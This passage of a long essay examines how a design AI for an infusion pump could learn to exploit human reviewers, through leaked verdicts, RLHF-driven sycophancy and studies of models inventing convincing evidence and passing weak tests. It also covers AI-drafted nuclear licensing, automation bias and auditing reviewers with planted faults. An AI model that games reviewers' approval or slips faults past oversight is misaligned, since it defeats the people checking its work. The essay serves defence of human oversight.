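An analyst can also make this mistake without meaning to cheat. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and 10,000 variables unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined the best 500. Accuracy on the test set was over 63 per cent, although no method could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent.

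### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, records each participant's best score. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the participant receives the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the participant receives the old score again and cannot tell whether the submission was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

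The Ladder works because it rarely reveals new information. With a margin of 5 percentage points, a score can improve only about 20 times. By Blum and Hardt's formula, about 360 bits can describe everything a participant learns from 1,000 submissions, while 1,000 scores rounded to five decimal places could carry about 16,600 bits. The Ladder's largest error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of held-out examples. As k increases, this error grows much more slowly than the false improvement under ordinary scoring.

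They also developed a version that sets its own margin with a statistical test. To strengthen the attack against it, they kept only the random lists that had improved on the previous best. The reported score still stayed within the error expected from the luckiest of k random lists. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later added randomness to the method and reduced the error from a rate of 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4.

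The remedy is weaker against someone with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A firm that runs ten copies of an AI has the same problem if each copy receives its own verdicts and shares them with the others.

A pump team could adapt the Ladder by asking ten nurses to compare each new door with the best one so far. The team would tell the AI the result only if at least eight nurses preferred the new door. If the doors were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 18 comparisons. This rule would withhold useful information from the AI, which could not distinguish a harmless change from one that every nurse hated.

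### Is outer-loop selection weaker?

Kaggle provides some evidence about outer-loop selection, because people there repeatedly rebuild their systems after seeing a score. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions and finds little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt also found little such evidence in a photo-quality contest with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions. They suggest that teams who use the leaderboard only to check for a clear improvement are, in effect, following the Ladder.

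This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's claim, but selection by people can still do harm. Suppose that 10 of every 100 candidate doors have a hidden weakness and that 10 of the 100 look excellent to nurses. Four of the excellent-looking doors are weak, perhaps because a thinner hinge moves more smoothly. If nurses choose the best-looking door, they are more likely to choose a weak one when they have more doors to choose from.

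Training on the nurses' scores has a similar effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce outputs that people are likely to approve of. In its idealised form, this training multiplies the chance of each output by e^(β × score), then rescales the chances so that they add up to 1. A larger β means stronger training. The table applies their formula to the doors, scoring those that look excellent as 1 and the rest as 0.

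| How the firm gets its door | Chance that the door is weak |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 10% |
| Nurses choose the best-looking of 8 | 26% |
| Nurses choose the best-looking of 50 | 40% |
| AI trained on nurses' scores, β = 3 | 30% |
| AI trained on nurses' scores, β = 10 | 40% |

Choosing among 50 doors does as much harm here as strong training, though the AI has learned nothing. Shapira and colleagues prove that both methods make a flaw more common if flawed outputs are over-represented among high-scoring ones. Neither method can amplify a flaw that the AI never produces. This is a good reason to remove weak doors with bench tests before nurses see them.

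The two kinds of selection differ more when flaws are rare. Choosing one of N candidates can multiply the chance of a flaw by at most N. If one door in 10,000 has an attractive but dangerous flaw, nurses choosing from eight doors will pick a flawed one at most eight times in 10,000. An AI that searches a million doors using a model of the nurses will almost certainly find one.

Outer-loop selection is therefore weaker mainly because people make few judgments. A firm that rebuilds its AI three times applies little selection pressure, but one that automates the rebuilding and replaces the nurses with a model could apply as much as in-loop selection. The engineers' own knowledge is a further risk, because pump engineers may talk to their reviewers and know exactly what they dislike, whereas a Kaggle team doesn't know the hidden labels.

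### How nurses differ from a test set

The mathematics of test sets depends on conditions that a panel of nurses does not meet. With 20,000 independent labels, the probability that a fixed model's score is wrong by 5 percentage points or more is below 10⁻⁴³, so a test set that large can reveal many bits of information and remain reliable.

Dwork and colleagues use this in a scheme called SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions but stops after a set number of failures. If at most ten of 1,000 answers are failures, about 78 bits can describe the whole list. Even after that much leakage, the probability of a misleading score on 20,000 labels would be below 10⁻¹⁹. A pump team could also stop sending verdicts after ten rejections, but it would not get the same guarantee, because nobody can claim that the probability of six nurses overlooking a given flaw is as low as 10⁻⁴³.

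Nurses also differ from test labels because they share training and routines. The attack on the leaderboard exploits luck in one set of labels, so it fails on a fresh set, but an AI that learns to hide a crack where nurses rarely look may succeed with the next panel too. For the same reason, engineers cannot simply use the number of nurses as n in the √(k/n) formula. Test sets can have shared weaknesses too, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes critics' concern that researchers build models that exploit quirks in the data.

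A panel of nurses is in some respects easier to mislead than a fixed test set, but it can catch failures that the test set would miss, because nurses can notice things nobody asked about. They may also become more alert after finding one fault.

### Experiments on models trained for approval

The best-known experiment on real reviewers is now mainly of historical interest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on judgments of similar answers and another trained on people's general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study relied on a few simple tests of their own.

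They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and ten students to judge the programs. Reviewers had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and did not know whether the model had produced it before or after training. Across 250 questions per task, reviewers approved more of the outputs after training, but correctness barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
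|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the reviewers wrote. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become lazy. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled reviewers far less often. That result would favour a divided pipeline, in which physical measurements determine the AI's reward.

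However, the experiment may not support its conclusion. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. In the forum version, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, they do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But their findings make Wen's percentages a poor basis for predicting how often a pump designer would mislead its reviewers.

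In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Shapira and colleagues cite reports that attribute such changes to training that put too much weight on short-term preferences.

Shapira and colleagues also tested their theory on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Rewards that favoured agreement over correction were common, and they changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested. The researchers propose a penalty for agreement that prevents training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. A pump team could use such a penalty only for a flaw it had already identified, so the penalty would not help with flaws that reviewers overlook.

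These results concern language models that produce text or code, and none measures leakage into a system that designs hardware. They make it plausible that training on approval can strengthen whatever appeals to reviewers, including faults. They don't show how many verdicts a design AI would have to be trained on before this mattered.

### Defences and their costs

The table lists five defences against leakage. Nobody has tested the full set in a divided pipeline.

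| Defence | What it limits | Main cost | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return only pass or fail | Comments | The AI has to guess what was wrong | One bit per verdict |
| Turn each rejection into a physical constraint | Comments and repeated revision | Engineers must find the cause and choose a number | The choice of constraint |
| Start each round from a fresh copy | Revision within a project | The AI loses what it learned about the problem | Anything engineers put in the new specification |
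| Never retrain on verdicts or accepted designs | Leakage between projects | The next model may repeat old mistakes | Lessons that engineers carry over |
| Keep a final panel's verdicts from the AI and its engineers | Selection by all four routes | New reviewers, and no help in improving the design | Nothing, unless someone acts on a rejection |

Returning only pass or fail is the easiest defence to enforce. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a similar restriction for scientific data, allowing only a yes-or-no answer to each hypothesis. But withholding the reason for a rejection can waste a great deal of reviewers' time. If any one of ten features could have caused the rejection, and the AI changes one at a time, it will need 5.5 trials on average to find the right one. Each trial also gives the AI another verdict, so withholding the reason can increase total leakage.

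Giving the AI a physical constraint avoids this search. The engineers find out why people rejected the design, then tell the AI only what must change, in terms that an instrument can check. If they choose from 50 measurable quantities and 20 possible limits for each, the constraint carries up to about 10 bits, which is more than a bare rejection carries. Most of those bits describe the machine, so it would be misleading to treat them as equivalent to a comment about a nurse.

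Fresh copies of the AI matter most for systems that keep a memory of earlier work. The new copy should receive the whole specification, without the rejected design or any mark showing which line changed. Otherwise it could infer what the nurses had objected to. Fresh copies do not prevent outer-loop selection, because the engineers remember every round.

A ban on retraining does not have to stop the AI from learning physics. The firm can train its next model on every design it simulated, whether or not nurses accepted it, as long as the files contain only physical results. The accepted designs must not appear more often than the others, because that would put the verdicts back into the training data.

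### One rejected pump

Suppose the AI finds a mechanism that saves power by moving the motor once every 20 seconds at low flow rates. The mechanism meets every limit in the specification, including flow accuracy. In a trial, four of six nurses think the pump has stopped, and two of them restart it.

The person in charge of user trials records the reasons for a rejection in a file that the AI never receives. The engineers then ask whether they can solve the problem without changing the mechanism. For example, a moving symbol on the screen might be enough to show that the pump is working, in which case nobody needs to tell the AI about the rejection.

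If the nurses still restart the pump, the engineers have to change the mechanism. Sending the AI the comment "nurses think a silent pump has stopped" would teach it how nurses interpret silence. A bare "fail" would reveal less, but the AI might change the door, the tube path or the motor's mounting in response. The engineers instead add to the specification: "At flow rates above 1 millilitre an hour, the motor must move at least once every 3 seconds."

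This line could also fail, because the AI may meet it with a movement too small for anyone to hear. The engineers might therefore need to specify a sound level at the bedside as well. They enter both numbers in the record of assumptions, with the trial as evidence, and give the complete specification to a fresh copy of the AI. The new mechanism goes through bench tests before any nurse sees it.

Before the team releases the pump, a final panel of nurses from another hospital tries it. The nurses have not seen the earlier versions, and neither the AI nor the engineers have used their verdicts. This is the closest the firm can get to an independent audit, although these nurses may share some habits with the first group.

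If the final panel rejects the pump, the firm can abandon the design or fix it. If the firm uses the rejection to fix the design, that panel has become part of the design process, and a new panel is needed for the next version. Each further attempt also gives a dangerous pump another chance to pass. If each panel has a 10 per cent chance of passing a dangerous pump, and the panels' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three panels passes it is about 27 per cent. The firm should therefore limit the number of panels before the first one meets, and decide then what it will do if the last one rejects the pump.

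## Keeping human judgment in place under competitive pressure

A firm that fixes the number of final panels in advance may still change its mind when a rival's pump reaches hospitals first. If it openly deleted the panel from the design procedure, staff, customers and the regulator would see the change and could object. It could also keep the panel in the procedure but weaken it, by giving the nurses ten minutes with the pump instead of a day or letting one manager sign for all six of them. The paperwork would stay the same, so nobody outside the room would see a change to object to.

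Nuclear licensing in the United States has been under pressure to go faster since 2025. AI there drafts documents meant to satisfy a regulator, a task that a divided pipeline would leave to people. Nobody there uses such a pipeline, but the case is useful because the agencies have published a good deal about what the AI does and what people still do.

### A licence document in one day

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors, while the Department of Energy (DOE) can authorise experimental ones under its own rules. A company that has tested a reactor under DOE's rules and wants to sell it must turn its safety analysis into an NRC application. DOE (2026) announced in March that Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, had done part of such a conversion in one day, producing 208 pages. DOE estimates that the same work would take a team of people four to six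 weeks.

In the test described in Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), experts had already written a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor. They had also written instructions for each step, including how the tool, Gordian, should check its own work. Gordian retrieved passages from the analysis and related documents, and could also consult federal regulations and the NRC's document database. It used these sources to write chapter 5 of an application, with citations.

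An expert then reviewed the result for accuracy, gaps, consistency and grammar, and compared it to a "Revision 0", the first issue of a document that engineers expect to revise. The tool did not always distinguish a safety limit from an operating range. For example, a hypothetical coolant might normally run at up to 750 °C and be unsafe above 900 °C. A document that confuses the two could lead operators to treat 890 °C as routine. The mistaken sentence would read well and cite a genuine source, so only someone who knew the plant would notice the error.

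The AI probably saves a lot of time, but DOE compares the day it took with the weeks a team would need and doesn't report how long the expert spent. At ten minutes a page, reviewing 208 pages takes about 35 hours, which is most of a working week. The reactor was also hypothetical, so nobody had to decide whether to license it.

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rougher result from Idaho National Laboratory, where a Microsoft tool wrote the overview chapter of a safety analysis. The government's cloud service limited the team to GPT-4o, an already old OpenAI model. Safety analysts found that the draft included boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which were not part of this reactor's design. It also gave a power of 600 megawatts, although the test facility can hold at most 20, and contained parts of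 a conversation between the tool's agents. The analysts still estimated that starting from this draft would save about half the time, though this was their opinion, not a measurement.

Conspicuous errors like these are easy to catch. The study can't show how many subtle errors the analysts missed, because nobody knew how many the draft contained. Newer models did better in the same study. As the conspicuous errors disappear, the remaining ones will be harder to find, and reviewers will have less reason to look for them.

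### Less time to decide

The White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 18 months to decide whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and one year to decide whether an existing reactor may keep running. It also told the agency to reorganise and cut staff, though it allowed some functions, including new reactor licensing, to grow. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping the fees the agency can recover, so the agency loses money when a review takes too long.

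The order gave the NRC 18 months, until late November 2026, to turn these instructions into final rules. By early July the agency had proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026).

The NRC can still refuse an application under a deadline, but a reviewer with an unanswered question in the seventeenth month must either recommend refusal or drop the question. With fewer colleagues, there is also less chance that someone else will pursue it.

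Supporters of faster licensing reasonably complain about the time and work it takes. Idaho National Laboratory's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) cites recent licensing efforts that required hundreds of thousands of staff hours and millions of pages of review. DOE adds that the process involves several rounds of manual document review and minor clerical adjustments, which can take years.

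The NRC has openly proposed to reduce one part of its own review. When a company applies to build a commercial version of a reactor that DOE or the Department of War has already authorised, the NRC would rely directly on that authorisation. NIRS (2026), a group that opposes nuclear power, filed comments against the proposal together with several other organisations, which they could do because the agency had published the text and invited comments. When a reviewer simply starts to read faster, nobody publishes a notice, so outsiders don't get the same chance to object.

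### Assistants for applicants and reviewers

The NRC also uses AI itself. Since August 2025, its staff have had SimplifAI, a chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model and answers questions using the agency's documents (FedScoop, *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, 2026). The agency's chief data officer credits AI with shortening licensing reviews (Graham, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, 2026). The agency is exploring further uses in licensing, rulemaking and inspections (FedScoop, *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*).

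Nuclear plant operators have AI assistants trained on Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) documents. The start-up Atomic Canyon used a government supercomputer to train models that search and analyse nuclear documents, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers new era nuclear AI*. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that the company's assistant, NIVA, combines models trained on the NRC's public information with the industry's operating records. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* lists Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, among the companies that tried NIVA in a six-month pilot.

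The NRC's public files include questions its staff asked about earlier applications and the reasons for their decisions. A model trained on these files can learn what the regulator looks for. That helps an honest applicant submit a complete application, but it could also help a weak application look strong. NIVA's first tools give plant staff access to technical knowledge and operating experience, and nobody has reported this misuse.

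Similar tools on both sides could also miss the same errors. Idaho's drafting tool and the NRC's chatbot, for instance, both used OpenAI models. If a drafter and a checker each miss one error in ten, only one in 100 gets past both when their mistakes are independent, but one in ten does when they miss the same errors. This matters only if reviewers come to depend on SimplifAI when deciding where to look, since it does not approve applications.

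### Who drafts, who checks and who decides

Reports that AI has sped up licensing often run together three kinds of work.

| Work | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Gordian wrote 208 pages in a test | Experts wrote the source documents and the tool's instructions |
| Checking | Gordian checks its own output, and SimplifAI finds information for NRC staff | An expert reviewed the test document, and NRC staff review real applications |
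| Deciding | No reported use | The NRC grants or refuses the licence |

Drafting is the only work that AI has largely taken over, and in these tests only for single chapters about a hypothetical reactor. AI may take over checking too, since DOE plans a "reviewing agent" to compare AI-written documents with NRC guidance before anyone submits them. If the drafting tool rewrites its text until the text passes the agent's review, the agent's approval will no longer be an independent check, as with the automated score for floating platforms.

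A human decision can also become a formality even when the decision itself isn't automated. For example, an official might have two days to rule on a reactor application that an AI drafted, and read only a summary that another AI wrote. The official still decides, but almost everything they know about the reactor came through an AI.

### The objection that writing is safety work

The best-known objection to DOE's approach comes from Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf in the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). Khlaaf is the head AI scientist at the institute, which is critical of the AI industry. According to the institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, both support nuclear energy, and Guerra attributes its safety partly to the time people spend on licensing.

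They argue that the documents are only a means of getting the people responsible for a plant's risks to understand and control those risks. Engineers gain this understanding by working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. For example, an engineer who has to write that a valve closes within two seconds must find out whether it does, and may ask what happens if it takes four. If an AI copies the figure from another document, the application contains the same sentence, but nobody has asked what happens if the valve is slower.

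Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that expert review can make up for this. Convincing text with small errors and omissions is hard to check, and they expect checking it properly would take longer than writing it. They cite an experiment in which experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI. This is weak evidence for their claim, because the experiment did not involve safety documents and tested the tools of early 2025, which have since improved greatly. They also cite a more relevant 2025 NASA review, which found no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise the writing of safety arguments. The AI Now Institute argues in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* that the federal government should ban generative AI from nuclear permitting.

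DOE says "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". A spokesperson told Nuclear News that Gordian also finds missing or inconsistent information that several rounds of human review might miss. At the NRC, chief enterprise architect Nicholas Buggs said in FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* that staff always validate what their tools produce. Caroline Carusone, the agency's chief AI officer, wants employees to know how to challenge a result and when human judgment must prevail. Khlaaf is not reassured, and in the AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms* she criticises slides that she reads as setting out a nuclear AI strategy that includes eliminating human intervention.

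The objection is weaker against the Gordian test than against AI drafting in general, because experts had already written the safety analysis. Turning it into an NRC chapter is more like translation, though translators also find mistakes, and a person who had to label every temperature as a limit or an operating range would notice where the original was unclear. The objection is stronger against Idaho's test, in which AI wrote part of the safety analysis itself. Sinha Roy and colleagues mention as an advantage that the team running the tool did not consist of nuclear safety specialists, which Guerra and Khlaaf would see as the problem.

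Whether DOE and the NRC are right depends on how many errors their experts miss, and neither agency's account gives a figure. The number may also rise over time, because today's reviewers learned to judge safety analyses by writing them, and future reviewers may not get that practice. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that AI could deskill operators, regulators and researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) ask who in their own profession will supply the knowledge that AI builds on in the long term. A pump firm could postpone the problem by having junior engineers write some regulatory claims and run some trials with nurses themselves every year.

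### Why one firm's restraint may not last

Much of the pressure in nuclear licensing comes from the government, but a pump maker is more likely to feel it from competitors. Suppose two firms sell similar pumps, and each must decide whether to keep its full human review. The table shows one firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, using invented figures.

| | Rival keeps full review | Rival cuts review |
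|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps full review | 10 | 5 |
| Firm cuts review | 14 | 8 |

The firm earns more by cutting its review, whatever its rival does. But if both firms cut, each earns 8 million instead of 10 million, perhaps because recalls make hospitals wary of all such pumps. Neither can fix this alone, because a firm that restores its review while its rival does not earns only 5 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even a firm with excellent AI can be caught in it, because the cost is in the human work, and a fast AI makes cutting that work even more profitable.

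An outside penalty can change the result. If cutting the review adds an expected cost of more than 4 million, the firm does better to keep it whatever its rival does. The expected cost is the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone proves the review was inadequate. If that chance is one in ten, the penalty must exceed 40 million. If orderly paperwork reduces the chance to one in 50, the penalty must exceed 200 million. Penalties therefore work best when someone can tell a real review from an empty one.

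The table also assumes that hospitals can't tell which firm reviews its pumps properly. If they could, some would pay more for the better-reviewed pump, and a firm would lose less by reviewing properly.

### Liability, licences and the EU AI Act

Liability makes a firm pay when a defective product injures someone. The US Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that FDA clearance through the 510(k) process does not generally block such claims, so a pump maker can usually still be sued. A patient's lawyers can ask for the design records, and an approval that took 20 seconds would look bad in court. But liability does not directly require a review. A firm can buy insurance and accept the risk, and the managers who cut the review may have left before anyone is hurt. Liability is even weaker for reactor operators, because the Price-Anderson Act limits what they have to pay after an accident.

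The rules for professional engineers require more of the individual engineer. In US states, a licensed engineer who seals a drawing must have been in responsible charge of the work, which the profession's model law defines as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers applied this rule to AI in ethics Case 24-02, in which an engineer gave AI-generated plans only a cursory review. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features. The society's review board accepted the use of the tool but found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge.

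This standard requires more than a signature at the end. But many states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer, so a pump's designers may not need a licence. A firm could adopt the rule voluntarily by naming one engineer for each human-facing judgment. That engineer must have taken part in the work and be able to refuse to sign without risking their job. Under competitive pressure, this freedom to refuse is the hardest condition to guarantee.

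Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the only one of these rules that mentions automation bias. It requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

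Article 14 makes it possible for a person to overrule the AI, but it can't ensure that anyone does. It applies to high-risk systems in use, such as an AI inside a medical device, but probably not to a tool that designed the device's gears. It also doesn't apply yet. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

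### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not report it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested students in a simulated cockpit. When a usually reliable computer aid failed to announce certain events, the students using it responded correctly to only 59 per cent of them, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid.

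Professionals are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
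|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. Training in AI may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. All could consult a language model's advice on six written cases, but for half of the doctors the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, and the others 84.9 per cent. Telling people about automation bias, as Article 14 requires, therefore seems unlikely to eliminate it.

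People may also get worse at working without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI that points out growths. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

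All three studies of professionals concern medical diagnosis, and the experiments with planted errors included far more errors than a good AI would make. The studies show that experts can follow wrong advice, but not how often a pump engineer or an NRC reviewer would. At a software company, He and colleagues found a rise in approvals without comment, which may be a related pattern in ordinary work.

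A divided pipeline avoids this bias in human-facing judgments because its AI gives no verdict on whether a nurse can read the screen, so the nurse has none to agree with. The bias can still affect people who check the AI's physical results, such as a predicted flow error. It also returns to human-facing judgments if the firm lets an AI summarise the nurse trials or rank the screens. The firm can limit its effect by having reviewers write down their own verdicts before they see anyone else's, including a machine's.

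### Checking that the reviews are real

An inspector can start by checking how long each review took. Someone who approves a 208-page document in an hour has averaged about 17 seconds a page and can't have checked much of it. For a pump, the inspector could compare the length of each nurse trial with the time it takes to load the tubing, set a dose and respond to an alarm. A very short review is good evidence that the reviewer made no real judgment, but a long one is little evidence of a careful review, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

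The share of designs that reviewers reject also helps show whether they are catching faults. Suppose later complaints suggest that 5 per cent of designs have a serious human-facing fault, and reviewers claim to catch four in five of these. They would then be expected to reject about 4 per cent of designs. The chance of their rejecting none of 200 would be about three in 10,000, so a record without rejections would be strong evidence against the claim. Managers should not set a target for rejections, though, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good designs over trivial matters.

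Organizations can test reviewers directly by planting faults in the work they check. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage. A pump firm could give reviewers a design with a door that needs two hands, an alarm too quiet for a ward, or instructions that switch between pounds and kilograms. DOE could swap a safety limit and an operating range in an AI-written chapter. DOE is developing a way to grade Gordian's performance, but that would not test the experts who check Gordian.

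Catching every planted fault proves less than it seems to, for the same reason as DUCTILE's ten passes out of ten. If reviewers miss a share m of faults, and each fault is an independent test, they will catch all n planted faults with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that the result still allows at 95 per cent confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted faults, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
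|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Reviewers who catch 20 out of 20 planted faults may still be missing one fault in seven. To bring the upper limit on their miss rate down to 5 per cent, they must catch 59 out of 59. If they miss one of the 59, the limit rises to about 8 per cent, and they would have to catch 92 out of 93 to bring it back to 5 per cent.

A reviewer who gets two planted faults a month takes about two and a half years to reach 59. The firm can reach that number sooner by combining several reviewers' results, but a weak reviewer may then go unnoticed. If ten reviewers get about six faults each, one who misses a fault in five still has a 26 per cent chance of catching all six.

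The planted faults should also be rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people searching cluttered images for objects missed 7 per cent of them when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. A firm that plants a fault in every second design would keep its reviewers unusually alert and overestimate how well they do the rest of the time. Testers can also plant only kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of, so a good result is weak evidence that reviewers would catch entirely new ones.

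Someone outside the design team should keep the list of planted faults and confirm that each one is gone before release. The firm should decide before the test what miss rate would stop a release, since a manager facing a deadline will find reasons to excuse a bad result. It could also show the results to hospitals and the regulator, so that customers can reward a firm that reviews its pumps properly.

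The detailed list of missed faults needs more protection than the overall miss rate. The list records exactly what the firm's reviewers overlook, so the design AI must never receive it.
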